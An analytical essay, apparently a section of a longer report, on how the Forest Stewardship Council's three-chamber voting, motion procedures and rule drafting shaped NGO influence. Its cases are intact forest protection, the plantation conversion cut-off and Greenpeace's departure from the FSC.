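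The companies' influence under the 75/25 scheme, which the founders agreed in Toronto, depends on the voting threshold. If it was two thirds, the social and environmental groups could together pass whatever they agreed on, and the companies, with 25%, could neither pass nor block a motion alone. To block one, they would have needed allies with at least another 8.4% of the total vote, about a ninth of the combined social and environmental chamber. With a simple majority, and with the social and environmental groups holding 37.5% each, the companies would have had more influence. They could have joined either group to outvote the other, as in a system where any two of three chambers can pass a motion.

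With three equal chambers, a two-thirds test alone would let two unanimous chambers override the third, since together they hold exactly two thirds of the vote. Requiring a majority in every chamber gives each one a veto and makes the FSC's rule much harder to satisfy. If each chamber votes yes half the time, independently of the others, half of all motions pass under a rule requiring two chambers out of three, and one in eight passes under the FSC's rule. If each votes yes 80% of the time, the shares are about 90% and 51%.

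IUCN members debated a milder version of this trade-off when some proposed requiring a two-thirds majority to adopt motions. According to IUCN's *Improvements process on majority required to adopt motions* (2021), supporters thought this would avoid highly divisive situations and encourage people to work together, while opponents feared it would make IUCN less able to adopt innovative motions that change the status quo. Both are probably right, because a high threshold forces people to bargain but also favours those who are content with the existing rules.

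### Why real chambers pass more

One in eight is much too pessimistic a forecast for the FSC. Splits within chambers do not explain the difference by themselves, even though they mean that a proposer does not need to win a whole bloc. Suppose that the yes share in each chamber is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that the three shares are independent. The chance that all three are above 50% is again one in eight, and some of those motions fall short of two thirds overall, so only 5 in 48, or about 10%, pass.

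Motions pass more often than that when the chambers tend to agree. If the three chambers always voted alike, half of all motions would pass under any of these rules, including the FSC's. Some FSC practices make agreement more likely. The two members who second a motion must come from the two chambers the proposer does not belong to, so every motion starts with at least one supporter in each chamber (FSC, *Motions 2025*, 2025). Proposers also drop or merge some motions before the vote, as many did in Vancouver (FSC US, 2017), which probably removes the least popular ideas.

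Members also do not always vote as one would expect from their chambers. In 2022 they voted on a Board motion to allow certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020. Earthsight reported that the motion won large majorities in all three chambers and that many environmental groups favoured it more strongly than some companies did, although it might have been expected to divide the two.

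One advantage of a split chamber is that it gives a proposer something to bargain for. If 45% of the economic chamber supports a motion, it is worth changing the wording to win over another 10% of its vote. The FSC's members apparently had to learn this. Mongabay's *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), a commentary by a veteran of eight Assemblies, recounts that after the disastrous Assembly of 1996 members worked out how to negotiate across chambers, and that this won key motions broad support in 1999.

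The same writer thought the method had broken down in Vancouver because economic members had voted as a bloc to defeat the motions that mattered most to the other two chambers. They raised so many red cards that people called it the "red sea", and they neither explained their votes nor took part in the negotiations beforehand. If that is accurate, the economic chamber was behaving much like the bloc in the table, and no amount of support from the other chambers could have passed those motions. But the chamber did not always vote as a bloc. At the same Assembly, 47% of its vote was in favour of Statutory Motion 2, which failed because it needed another 6.5%.

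## Turning a vote into a binding rule

Before the Assembly votes on a motion, other people settle its wording and its place in the queue. After the vote, staff, drafting groups, directors and auditors work out what the motion requires of a particular forest manager. The chambers have equal weight at only some of these stages.

### Reaching the floor

Members who wanted a motion voted on at the October 2025 Assembly in Panama had to submit it by 31 January, with a seconder from each of the other two chambers. Motions went to the Motions Committee, which the Board appoints and which acts on its behalf. According to FSC's *Mociones en la AG 2025*, the committee may accept, reject, or refine a motion, and negotiate the merging of similar ones. Its job was narrower under the protocol for the 2014 Assembly in Seville, when it was to check that motions met the submission rules and send back any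 that did not, so that proposers could correct them (FSC 2014).

The committee accepted 48 of 49 motions in 2025. The FSC's results list only 42, so proposers probably merged or withdrew the other six in the months before the meeting. The committee probably influences motions mainly by advising proposers during those months, because proposers have good reason to take advice from people who can reject their motions.

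Next, an unweighted survey sets the order of the policy motions. FSC's 2025 Rules of Procedure justify leaving out the chamber weights on the ground that they are for voting on motions, not ranking them. But a motion that ranks low may never reach a vote in the Assembly.

An unweighted survey disadvantages the smallest chamber most. The sociologist Magnus Boström (2010) reports in *The challenges in achieving the "social" dimension of sustainable development* that the FSC had 829 members in December 2009: 336 in the economic chamber, 342 in the environmental chamber and 151 in the social chamber. If all of them had answered a survey like the one in 2025, the social chamber would have provided 18% of the responses on the order of debate, compared with a third of the vote on each motion. The proportions may have shifted since then.

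Even so, the survey improves on 2014, when the presiding officer, normally the Board's chair, chose the order. It also keeps some worthwhile ideas from reaching a vote. FSC lists Motion 12/2025, on strengthening collaboration between the chambers, among those members never voted on, either because its proposers withdrew it or because it ranked too low.

### Changing the text in Panama

Chambers can bargain most easily when everyone is in the same building. In 2014 proposers could amend their motions until the evening before the debate, but the 2025 rules required them to finish their changes by 19 September, five weeks before the Assembly. During the Assembly week, each of the three chambers could then choose one motion for amendment. Ten members from each chamber had to sign in support, and they had to be in Panama, so members who joined online could vote on the amended motion but could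 not help get it amended.

The rules also limited these amendments to motions that needed only final details to win support across the chambers, and the Board decided each request. After several members asked for more flexibility, the Board proposed letting each chamber choose two motions to amend. The Board would check only that the amended text was legal and the paperwork complete. Each amended motion would get at most 20 minutes on Friday, the last day. The new terms needed the members' approval to take effect.

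Some limit is reasonable because the Assembly works in several languages and people voting from home need time to read a new text. For the same reasons, the rules required staff to circulate a translation at least 24 hours before the debate. But a tight limit hurts motions that fall slightly short in one chamber, as Statutory Motion 2 did in 2017, because a late compromise might be enough to pass them. Under the 2025 rules, that motion's supporters would have had to persuade a chamber to use its only place on it.

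Each of the ten signatures counts equally, whatever the signer's voting weight. A large chamber can supply them easily, but a chamber with few delegates in the room may struggle, and its delegates can ask for a lot in return for signing.

A motion's proposer has three minutes to present it. A member of the secretariat then gives what the rules call an objective assessment, including the motion's effects on the FSC's strategy and operations, and members have two minutes each to speak. In 2014, staff spoke in the debate only if the presiding officer asked them to. Even if staff deliver the assessment fairly, it can easily shape the discussion because it comes straight after the proposer's speech. Members then vote electronically under the double threshold. A committee balanced by chamber checks the result, and an outside body certifies it.

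### What the Board must do with a motion that passes

A statutory motion binds the FSC as soon as the Assembly closes, subject to legal confirmation. A policy motion is an instruction, so someone still has to write the rules that carry it out.

FSC's 2014 protocol treated adopted policy motions as "initiatives" that the Assembly submitted to the Board, which only had to say what steps it would take in response. The statutes have since become much stricter. A clause that FSC reproduces in the 2025 rules puts the members' decisions above all others in the organisation. Neither the Board nor the secretariat may modify an adopted motion, and nobody in the organisation may issue a policy that contradicts its intent.

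The same clause makes the Board responsible for carrying out the motion within a reasonable time and reporting on progress. If the motion proves impossible or has undesirable side effects, the Board must tell the members. But the clause sets no deadline and names no one to rule on whether a plan respects a motion's intent. Members who think the Board has strayed can complain when it reports, vote for different directors, or bring another motion to the next Assembly, which may be three years away.

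Much therefore depends on the work plan that FSC staff write for each adopted motion, and some motions leave them a lot of discretion. Judging by its title, Motion 32/2025 calls for simpler rules without specifying which requirements to remove. A timber company would probably want to cut its most expensive paperwork first, but a conservation group might regard some of that paperwork as the only evidence an auditor has. Motion 45/2025 would replace fixed thresholds for protecting intact forest landscapes, which are large unbroken areas of natural forest, with conservation outcomes that someone has to define. The people who write the first list of options will influence the result, and members do not elect them.

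### Drafting by consensus

Boström reports that the FSC also tries to give each chamber an effective part in drafting revisions to its policies and standards. He cites Klooster's study of the plantation rules review, which found people from all three chambers and every continent in the drafting group and the public consultations. The group that settled the principle on natural forests in 1999 was balanced in the same way. The chambers have equal seats in such a group, so the votes don't need weighting.

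These groups are supposed to reach consensus, meaning the absence of sustained opposition rather than unanimity. In the Assembly, the double threshold determines whether consensus exists, but in a group of a dozen people someone has to judge whether an objection is sustained. A member who dislikes a clause but stops arguing has in effect accepted it, while one who proposes alternative text at every meeting can hold it up. This is a good way to protect a minority with strong reasons, but it also favors people who can attend every meeting, follow the technical detail and argue in the language of the draft.

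The finished draft goes to the Board for approval. Each of the six sub-chambers has two of the twelve Board seats, one of which comes up for election every two years. Under the 2014 statutes, three of a chamber's four directors could hold up a rule that the Assembly had told the Board to produce, even though the whole Board could not lawfully change the motion behind it.

It is less clear who chooses the directors. FSC's current statutes reserve each seat for a sub-chamber but have the whole Assembly fill it, under the same quorum and voting-power articles as motions. On a literal reading, a candidate for a southern social seat would also need a majority among the companies. The statutes do not specify how this works when several candidates compete, and in practice FSC may let each sub-chamber choose.

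An FSC list of directors has individual members in both northern social seats, although individuals hold at most a tenth of that sub-chamber's vote. To win, they almost certainly needed support from organisations, which may have backed them because few unions or NGOs can spare an employee for a four-year post.

### The national standard and the audit

A new global rule applies to most forests only indirectly, through indicators that national groups adapt. FSC (2019) describes a hierarchy of ten principles, 70 criteria, and a set of international indicators for each criterion. According to Boström, the national groups copy the balance among the three chambers.

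A national group can copy the balance between chambers more easily than it can fill the seats. If the social seats in a British group went only to FSC members, there would be seven to choose from. National bargaining can also produce a different result from global bargaining, since companies and campaigners in a timber-exporting country may have little in common with the delegates who voted in Panama.

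According to *Biodiversity conservation through forest certification* (Elbakidze and Dawson, 2022), the FSC had recently made its international rules more prescriptive after critics complained of inconsistency between countries. That leaves national groups less to decide, which helps NGOs in countries where industry dominates the national group. But it also moves decisions away from the people who live near the forest and towards international meetings that few of them attend.

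The chambers do not vote when a certification body audits a forest for its five-year certificate. Environmental and social groups can still affect the outcome, because certification includes consultation with local interests and NGOs can file complaints against forest companies and certifiers. But they can do so only if someone nearby knows what the standard requires. Boström quotes a union source who said unions around the world had found it hard to train shop stewards to recognise certification and take part in discussions about it.

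### Who can afford to take part

Boström and Tamm Hallström (2010), in *NGO Power in Global Social and Environmental Standard-Setting*, studied how far NGOs can use their place in such bodies. They compared the FSC with the Marine Stewardship Council and with the process that produced ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility. They found that NGOs can have an impact, which they attributed to four kinds of power. Symbolic power is a trusted name, cognitive power is knowledge and skill in argument, and social power is the ability to build alliances. Monitoring power is presumably the ability to check what companies do and expose it. They also concluded that the way these organisations work makes NGO power and participation harder to sustain in the longer term.

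Money is not one of the four, but it comes first in Boström's separate report on the FSC from the same year. He and his colleagues conducted 29 interviews between 2006 and 2009 with members of all three chambers, FSC staff and a few outsiders, and one of them observed the 2008 Assembly in Cape Town. In this account, the widest gap is not between companies and NGOs in general, because large environmental groups such as WWF have research budgets and employees who follow FSC business every day. When people in the economic chamber named the most influential members, they mentioned environmental NGOs but not social ones.

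Social groups tended to lack all of this. Some representatives came from small farming or forest communities, had only a few years of schooling, and struggled to follow debates in English or Spanish. Their chamber was also divided. One union official said some communities opposed his union's demands for the minimum wage because the company had given them a school or a water supply and they feared a strike would close it down. An Indigenous representative attending her first Assembly, in Cape Town, described quiet coalition-building in every corridor, led by a small elite who knew all the policy documents.

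The evidence is mostly about perceptions, and Boström found further interviewees through the first ones, which may have favoured the well connected. He also had trouble reaching social groups. If anything, the interviews understate the problem, since the groups with the least time for the FSC probably had the least time for a researcher. Some answers connect participation to the rules themselves. Interviewees considered unions the strongest social members and the labour standards the strongest social standards. The unions may have won those standards, though existing international labour agreements may also have made their case easier.

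Defenders of the FSC can answer that it does more than most organisations to offset these differences. The social chamber's 151 members had a third of the vote in 2009, and some interviewees, mainly companies, thought this gave each member too much power. Working groups reserve places for the social chamber. The secretariat helps to pay for travel, and European governments have also contributed. In the plantation review, a Swedish environmental NGO and Sweden's development agency paid for a member from a southern country to take part. A union representative said that side events in Cape Town had helped his group work out its position and get other members to listen.

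Without the reserved places, social groups would probably have very little say, but the help they receive is limited. Under FSC's statutes, a member who cannot afford to attend an Assembly may ask the secretariat for aid, with priority for the south. The aid depends on available funds and the Board's approval. One NGO representative told Boström that flying ten people to a meeting in Europe was extremely expensive. When a richer NGO pays instead, its own priorities may influence who goes. A member of the secretariat also worried about creating an elite of Indigenous delegates who travelled to international meetings and no longer represented anyone at home.

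Remote voting has probably made the Assembly cheaper to attend since Boström's interviews. It helps less in the years between Assemblies, when working groups and national groups write the rules. Following that work requires someone to read drafts throughout the year, and travel grants do not pay for that time. Unions also have other priorities, mainly recruiting members and negotiating with employers. One union official told Boström that certification fell outside that work and was a low priority because his organisation had so few people to do everything else.

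## Checking whether NGOs changed the rules

A claim that NGOs had influence in the FSC holds only if the adopted text moved towards what they asked for, it would not have moved without them, and forest managers then changed their practices. Winning a vote is not enough, because companies might have accepted the same rule anyway, or a strict rule might apply to so few forests that it makes no difference.

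It is fairly easy to compare an NGO's request with the rule that followed, but harder to work out what would have happened without the NGOs. The best evidence comes from the rules in place before the NGOs began campaigning, records of who proposed and resisted the change, and the rules of rival schemes set up by industry. Evidence of changes in forest management is the scarcest, because auditors check whether a company meets a rule, not how it would have managed the forest otherwise. NGOs also disagree with one another, so it is not always clear whose request to compare with the rule.

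### What Greenpeace won in 2014

Motion 45/2025, on protecting intact forest landscapes, followed more than ten years of argument over these large, unbroken natural forests. The FSC requires them to cover at least 50,000 hectares, be at least 10 kilometres wide and show minimal influence from human economic activity. The world had 12.8 million square kilometres of such land in 2000 and lost about 7% of it by 2013, according to *Intact Forest Landscapes* (Davies, 2025), a discussion paper that the FSC's Board requested. Timber harvesting caused 37% of the loss, the largest share. Logging roads can end an area's intactness even if most of the trees stay standing, which makes the concept awkward for the FSC, since it certifies logging.

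Greenpeace did not introduce the FSC to the idea of protecting such forests. The 1994 Principles and Criteria already required managers to conserve primary forest, though they could still cut timber in it. From 1999 managers also had to maintain the qualities of important "large landscape level forests", one kind of high conservation value, the FSC's term for forest features that need special care. But the rules gave no map, no minimum size and no share of the forest to leave alone, so auditors had little to measure a logging plan against. The critical *Progress Report 2013 Q2* called for strong, clear indicators for natural forests, especially intact landscapes.

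Greenpeace International took this demand to the 2014 Assembly in Seville as Motion 65. FSC US recalls that the campaign for it included custom-labelled soft drinks at the cocktail reception and leaves falling on the members. The motion required national standards to protect the vast majority of intact landscapes. Where no such standard was in place by the end of 2016, a default would apply, which FSC's English text defined as full protection for a core area of at least 80% of the intact landscape inside each certified management unit.

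FSC's *Haute valeur pour la conservation 2 (HVC2)* (2014) lists the two seconders as Amata, a company in the southern economic sub-chamber, and Forests of the World, a northern environmental NGO. No member of the social chamber seconded the motion, although the 2025 rules would have required one to. This may help explain a complaint from the time, recorded by Davies, that the motion largely ignored the role of Indigenous Peoples. Last-minute changes to the text only partly addressed the complaint.

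Mongabay (2014) reported that the motion passed with over 90% support, but gave no split by chamber. Because the three chambers' votes have equal weight, the motion must have had more than 70% support in each chamber, even if the other two were unanimous. The companies must therefore have voted for it by a wide margin.

Greenpeace clearly changed the text, and it seems unlikely that the same rule would have been adopted without it. The FSC had relied on general wording for fifteen years. Greenpeace's motion introduced the 80% default and the deadline, and there is no sign that any company had been asking for them.

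Greenpeace probably won so easily, with the companies' support, partly because some who voted yes thought they were agreeing to a milder rule. Davies found that many members in tropical countries had believed the rule would be compatible with reduced-impact logging, which limits the damage from felling and roads. Several of the people he consulted were surprised, or even sorry, that the motion had passed, now that its implications were clearer. The disagreement that the vote might have settled came up later, when people had to write the indicators.

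### How the 80% rule wore down

Davies traces the rule through advice notes, indicators and motions. Until Motion 45, companies also could not reduce any intact landscape below 50,000 hectares.

| Date | Rule for intact forest inside a certified management unit |
|---|---|
| September 2014 | Protect the vast majority, with 80% as the default after 2016 |
| January 2017 | Logging and road building may affect up to 20% |
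| July 2018 | National standards set aside 80% as core area, or go through a process to set another figure |
| June 2020 | Any national figure must be above 50%, with one narrow exception |
| January 2023 | Some certificate holders in Latin America and Central Africa may affect up to 50%, at first until the end of 2024, later until June 2026 |
| March 2025 | Some holders in countries with pilot projects may work in a very limited part of the core areas |
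| October 2025 | Motion 45 replaces the fixed shares |

Objections grew before the default took effect. *FSC to engage on new forest management standard* (2016) reports that the secretariat had warned the Board of serious concern in Canada, where the chambers were still negotiating a national solution. The Board worried about side effects in some of the FSC's most important countries, and told the secretariat to revise the default clause with national offices and participants in a forum in Bonn (FSC's report on the decision includes the resulting advice note). The revised clause kept the 80–20 proportion but let companies log and build roads within the 20% without first designating and fully protecting a core area.

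In 2017 members passed a motion for regional studies of the rule's effects. The studies found that certified companies managed a small share of the intact forest: 0.6% in the Brazilian Amazon, 1.4% in the Congo Basin, 2.3% in Russia and 7% in the Canadian provinces covered. The estimated effect on jobs also varied. In the Congo Basin, 80% protection would have cut employment by 27%, while the Canadian study projected no job losses within ten years. The committee in charge regarded the economic figures as a worst case because they left out other ways of earning money from a forest.

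The members responded in Bali in 2022 with Motion 23/2020, which let national groups propose temporarily protecting less than half of the intact forest in a unit. Like any motion, it needed a majority in the environmental chamber, so the companies could not have weakened the rule alone.

Another motion in Bali, Motion 46/2021, might have made strict protection easier to afford. It would have had the FSC develop incentives for protecting intact forests and Indigenous cultural landscapes. The environmental and social chambers supported it, but it failed because too little of the economic chamber did. Davies gives two suggested reasons: the approach was aimed mainly at supporting Indigenous Peoples and local communities, and its backers expected brands selling FSC products to pay into a fund. The economic chamber includes both the logging companies that lose income under an 80% rule and the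 manufacturers and retailers that would have helped make up for that loss.

National standards and companies followed the rule only in some places. By July 2025 the FSC had standards for 44 countries with intact forest. Nineteen used the 80% threshold, nine used 50%, and six predated the 2018 indicators and had no threshold. One Australian told Davies that the existing solution worked well in Australia. In Latin America and Africa, however, the organisation that oversees the FSC's certifiers had begun to fault them for failing to deal with companies that had not adjusted their logging plans to the rule. Some companies had apparently kept their certificates for years while logging under their old plans.

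Even if every certified company had set aside 80% of its intact forest, the rule would have covered only about 0.5% of the intact forest in the Brazilian Amazon, 1.1% in the Congo Basin and 5.6% in the Canadian provinces. Some of that forest would presumably have stayed standing without the rule.

Strict enforcement might have shrunk these shares further. Local FSC staff estimated that Brazil could lose 1.5 to 2.5 million of its 9.5 million certified hectares, and the Republic of the Congo about 3 million, nearly all of its certified area. In March 2025 the Board approved two temporary exemptions so that companies could keep their certificates while the pilot projects continued.

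### Who gained from Motion 45

By then people widely agreed that the FSC's approach to intact forests was not working, but they disagreed about why. Of the people Davies consulted, the larger group thought the thresholds made certification unprofitable and drove forests out of the system. A smaller group thought the FSC had never properly carried out Motion 65 and had kept lowering the thresholds to suit commercial interests.

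Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at Utrecht University and an individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed Motion 45/2025. Its text, in FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025), immediately replaces the fixed thresholds with management that maintains or restores a forest's ecological integrity. Managers must monitor wildlife and habitat beneath the canopy, for example by comparing logged and unlogged sites before and after logging. Certifiers must issue non-conformities if monitoring is flawed. Indigenous and traditional peoples assess whether the maps classify their forests correctly. Areas intact on 1 January 2017 keep a special status, with stricter management and monitoring requirements than other large landscapes of high conservation value.

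The motion passed by an overwhelming majority, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* and ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025). Neither gives the vote by chamber, but the double threshold means more than half of the environmental vote was in favour.

The timber industry regards the result as a gain. ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association, called the old rule untenable because some concessions would have had to protect more than half of their area, at a heavy loss. In *FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update Intact Forest Landscape conservation* (2025), the timber company Interholco welcomed the result as a turning point in a long stalemate.

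Zwerts thinks that forests gain as well. According to the motion's rationale, the FSC covers only 0.6% of the world's intact forest. If the FSC keeps its thresholds, he argues, companies will log much of the rest under weaker standards, and nobody will protect it. A company that leaves because of the threshold also no longer has to follow the FSC's other rules. The rationale cites a 2024 paper in *Nature*, with Zwerts as first author, which found that FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared with management outside the FSC. The paper is better evidence about practice than anything in the dispute over thresholds, but it concerns certification as a whole. It does not show that certified companies would protect wildlife as well after building roads through an intact landscape.

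Members who wanted the 80% rule enforced also have a strong argument from the FSC's own principles. Managers must maintain or enhance high conservation values, and Davies points out that nothing in the principle lets them lose part of one. Logging that breaks up an intact landscape arguably violates that principle, unless the FSC changes what it means by intact. Motion 45 does this by treating intactness as something forests have to varying degrees and can recover. This may well be better ecology, but it also opens up forest that the 2014 motion would have closed to most logging.

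The text moved a long way toward Greenpeace's request in 2014, and by 2025 it had moved much of the way back. Some of Greenpeace's influence remains, because without Motion 65 the FSC would probably have no list of intact landscapes to give a special status to. The effect of that status depends on requirements that a technical working group and the national groups still have to write. An environmental member proposed the reversal and most of the vote in his chamber supported it, so it doesn't fit well with a story of companies defeating NGOs.

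### Plantations on cleared land

NGOs disagreed over plantations from the start. The FSC originally refused to certify plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994, so that nobody could clear a forest, plant pulpwood and sell it under the label. In 2008 it adopted a Policy for Association, which let it cut ties with companies over forest conversion. FSC (2018) credits Greenpeace International with contributing to that policy. The policy affected companies including Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) and APRIL, two very large Indonesian pulp producers.

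Mongabay's *Drive for restoration and remedy behind NGO cautious support for FSC changes* (2022), a commentary, explains why some NGOs came to want a different rule. Many communities were still suffering from the clearances and struggling to get redress, and ruined landscapes needed restoring. A company that could never get back into the FSC had little reason to pay for either. The commentary also raises fairness between north and south, presumably because northern countries had cleared most of the forest they wanted to clear long before 1994, so the 1994 cutoff fell hardest on the south.

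According to GlobalSustain's *Updates on the Finalization of FSC Policy on Conversion* (2021), a repost of an FSC update, a working group first agreed to keep the 1994 cut-off and demand a tough remedy for anything cleared later, but could not agree on what the remedy should involve. The Board then proposed Motion 37/2021, which moved the cut-off to 2020. Companies responsible for clearing forest between the two dates could seek certification if they remedied the harm.

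The members passed Motion 37 in Bali in October 2022. *Resounding yes Motion 37*, published by Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that certifies forests, reports 90.18% in favour in the environmental chamber, 86.19% in the social chamber and 71.34% in the economic chamber. Preferred by Nature welcomed the result, and its director was particularly pleased that small forest businesses on land converted after 1994 could now join. It also saw an opening in the tyre industry, because many rubber plantations date from after 1994. The organisation stood to gain clients, but its argument does not depend on that. Richard Donovan, who later seconded Motion 45, made a similar argument before the vote. According to Preferred by Nature's account of his view, the 1994 date had kept the FSC from influencing how companies managed many tropical forests.

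Opponents thought the FSC was letting in the companies least fit to join. Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group, said that APP and APRIL had together cleared more than two million hectares of Indonesian rainforest and caused hundreds of conflicts with local communities. The group objected in *The FSC changes its rules* that certification would legitimise 26 years of harm. Earthsight said that the pulp and paper lobby had pushed for the change for years, and that companies could profit from the FSC's reputation before they had remedied any harm.

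The pulp companies wanted the date to move as it did, with or without the NGOs. The NGOs can plausibly claim credit for the duty to repair past harm, because a company seeking certification needed only the new date. The economic chamber could not pass the motion alone, and the other two chambers probably supported it in return for that duty. This is an inference from what each side needed, but it fits the reasons that NGO supporters gave. For Rainforest Action Network, which did not want the deal on any terms, the result was a defeat.

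Whether the remedy was worth the compromise depends on what happens in places such as Sumatra and Borneo. APRIL (2024) reported that about 90 people attended its forum on the process, 60% of them from communities and local NGOs, and that independent assessors were still collecting baseline information. In June 2024 a coalition of NGOs demanded that the FSC suspend the process. Earthsight's *FSC must terminate negotiations with paper giant APRIL* alleges that the corporate group behind APRIL was linked to the trade in timber from Mayawana Persada, a concession where clearing continued until the Indonesian government ordered a stop in April 2024.

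*Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, took the opposite view. It argued that the FSC should go ahead with the process and improve it along the way, and warned that further requirements would only delay the benefits to communities. The FSC does not list Motion 28 among the motions that passed, so the new requirements were not added to the process. But three years after the Bali vote, the dispute was still about how to deliver a remedy, and there was little evidence of whether the NGOs had made a good bargain.

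### Motions that NGOs lost or stopped

Both of these disputes ended in a new rule, so they probably make NGOs look more successful than they were. In Bali, the environmental chamber voted heavily for two measures against abuse of the label, but the economic chamber blocked both. Earthsight reports that Motion 30, on tracing wood through the supply chain to catch fraud, won 90% of the environmental vote and 74% overall, but the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. Motion 54 would have required companies that advertise a chain-of-custody certificate to handle at least some certified wood. It won 93% of the environmental vote and 69% overall, but 74% of the economic chamber opposed it.

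NGOs used their own veto at the same Assembly. Motion 34 would have changed the procedure and the grounds for expelling members. Earthsight, which had coordinated a critical open letter from 34 NGOs the year before, saw the motion as a way to expel members who had signed the letter. In the economic chamber, 73% of the vote supported the motion, but the social and environmental chambers rejected it. Comparing old and new rules would miss this influence, because a successful veto leaves the rules unchanged.

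### A comparison with an industry-backed scheme

Individual motions cannot show whether the FSC's rules as a whole are stricter than those companies would have written for themselves. The closest thing to a control group is a scheme that companies did write. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compares the FSC's American standard with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the national forest industry association founded as a friendlier alternative. Together the two schemes regulate about a third of the commercially harvested timberland in the United States.

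Earlier researchers disagreed about whether competition between such schemes drives standards up or down. Judge-Lord and his colleagues found that many of these disagreements came from different ideas of strictness, so they separated three of them. Scope is the range of issues the rules address. Prescriptiveness is the share of issues with mandatory requirements. Policy settings are the levels at which requirements are set, such as the largest clearcut a company may make. They tracked both schemes from 2008 to 2016 on 48 social and environmental issues taken from a report for the US Green Building Council.

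The two schemes had very similar scopes, which barely changed over the eight years. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's standard changed more. Most settings differ too much in kind to combine into a total score, but the FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's might benefit them.

On Indigenous rights, for example, the FSC required companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent, while SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights. The FSC prohibited clearing forest for other uses except in limited areas with clear conservation benefits, while SFI had no specific policy. Both schemes addressed wages, but SFI only required training on the wage rules. Someone who only counted the topics each scheme covered would have concluded that they were about equally strict.

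These findings support the view that NGOs changed the rules, with some reservations. The gap between the schemes may understate what NGOs achieved, because if the industry's association set up SFI to compete with the FSC, SFI is probably stricter than it would otherwise have been. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the chambers from the effect of having environmental groups as founders. An NGO that wrote a standard alone, without giving companies a vote, might have produced one at least as strict.

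The study also compares only written rules, not how well auditors apply them. *On The Ground 2011* (2011) collects 21 cases of concern under the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), the FSC's main international rival, which also covers SFI. In some of these cases, plantations or development replaced natural forest. But Earthsight has published damaging cases about FSC-certified companies too, and a list of bad cases does not show which scheme has the higher rate of them.

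### The NGOs that left

Some of the best-known NGOs gave up their FSC membership, which might seem odd if NGOs had won stricter rules than industry would have written. Some NGOs and some companies shared complaints about how the system worked. In 2008 FERN, an NGO that monitors the European Union's effect on forests, signed a joint statement with Greenpeace, the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, The Forest Trust, the timber company Precious Woods and an association of African forest companies. Preferred by Nature's *To stay or not to stay* (2011) lists what they wanted improved: the work of certifiers, the FSC's complaints procedure, and the rules on controlled wood, the uncertified material that companies may mix into labelled products.

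FERN left in early June 2011. It said there had been too little progress on the changes it requested in 2008, and that the FSC was moving closer to carbon offset standards, which FERN considered incompatible with its own work. According to Mongabay's *Ahead of meeting, Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) loses another supporter* (2011), FERN also thought moving closer to these standards was risky for an organisation trying to regain its credibility. The Swedish society had already left the FSC's Swedish branch in 2010 over what it regarded as greenwashing, but still supported the international body.

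Greenpeace stayed that year. Its representative, Grant Rosoman, told Preferred by Nature that members always ended up feeling the result was "OK but it's not great", and that this was the hardest thing to explain to his colleagues. He did not want to leave and fight from outside. Three years later Greenpeace won the vote on intact forests.

Greenpeace International announced on 26 March 2018 that it would not renew its FSC membership. Greenpeace International (2018) said that the FSC could protect forests and people's rights when companies and certifiers applied its rules properly, but that it no longer trusted the FSC alone to guarantee enough protection, especially in countries with weak governance. It also wanted all certification schemes to publish their assessment reports and maps of the areas their timber came from, so that outsiders could check them. According to ABC News' *Greenpeace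 leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018), it called the FSC a "tool for forestry and timber extraction".

Greenpeace left less than four years after winning the motion that mattered most to it. Its main stated reasons were that the rules did not work the same way everywhere and that outsiders could not see enough to tell where they were working. Winning more motions would have done little about either problem unless those motions changed how auditors work and what they publish.

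The FSC answered that it was indeed a tool for responsible forestry, which includes harvesting, and also a safeguard against illegal logging and deforestation. It said Greenpeace's departure would not alter the balance between the chambers because many other international environmental groups still helped to shape its policies. It also said that Greenpeace still regarded the FSC as the only choice for forest certification. Greenpeace partly confirmed this in its own announcement, advising companies that need new wood fibre to buy 100% FSC material, with additional checks. In CIFOR's *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*, a digest of press coverage, the FSC's director general, Kim Carstensen, called the loss sad and pointed to a 2014 study of certified concessions in the Congo Basin.

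Several national Greenpeace offices stayed in the FSC. Greenpeace USA kept its membership and a seat on the board of FSC US. It wanted North American companies to pursue certification, which could help responsible operations in the Canadian boreal forest and the American southeast gain recognition from buyers. It also valued the FSC as a place where opposing sides could settle disputes. Greenpeace International had expected offices in countries with stronger governance to stay and press for better implementation. The split suggests that the value of a vote depends on where the forest is, because a global rule needs capable local auditors and authorities to change how forests are managed.

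Despite the departures, the environmental chamber had 332 members in July 2025, according to Davies, only ten fewer than Boström reported for December 2009. Over the same period, the economic chamber doubled to 671 members and the social chamber grew by more than 80% to 277. With one vote per member, the environmental side's share of the vote would have fallen from 41% to 26%, but the chamber system kept it at a third. Membership figures don't measure lost expertise, though, and a few individual members can't easily replace an international NGO with staff to follow every draft. Davies heard worries in the chamber about dwindling membership, and a warning that abandoning protection for intact forests could drive more members away.

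### Power outside the Assembly

In Earthsight's 2021 open letter, *FSC is no longer fit for purpose and must urgently reform*, NGOs complained that the timber industry was drowning out environmental voices and usually getting weaker standards as a result. Read narrowly, as a claim about votes, this cannot be right, because no motion passes without a majority of the environmental vote. Moog, Spicer and Böhm (2015) make a better version of the complaint in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, arguing that market power outside the assembly limits what NGOs can win by voting inside it.

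The history of the 80% rule fits this argument. Certification is voluntary, so a company that finds a rule too expensive can let its certificate lapse and either join a cheaper scheme or do without a label, without having to win a vote. When the FSC's staff warned of losing millions of certified hectares in Brazil and the Congo, the Board approved exemptions without waiting for the Assembly. The rationale for Motion 45 includes making the FSC more attractive than rivals such as PEFC. The environmental members who voted for it may have believed that it was better for forests, but the companies' freedom to leave had already narrowed their options.

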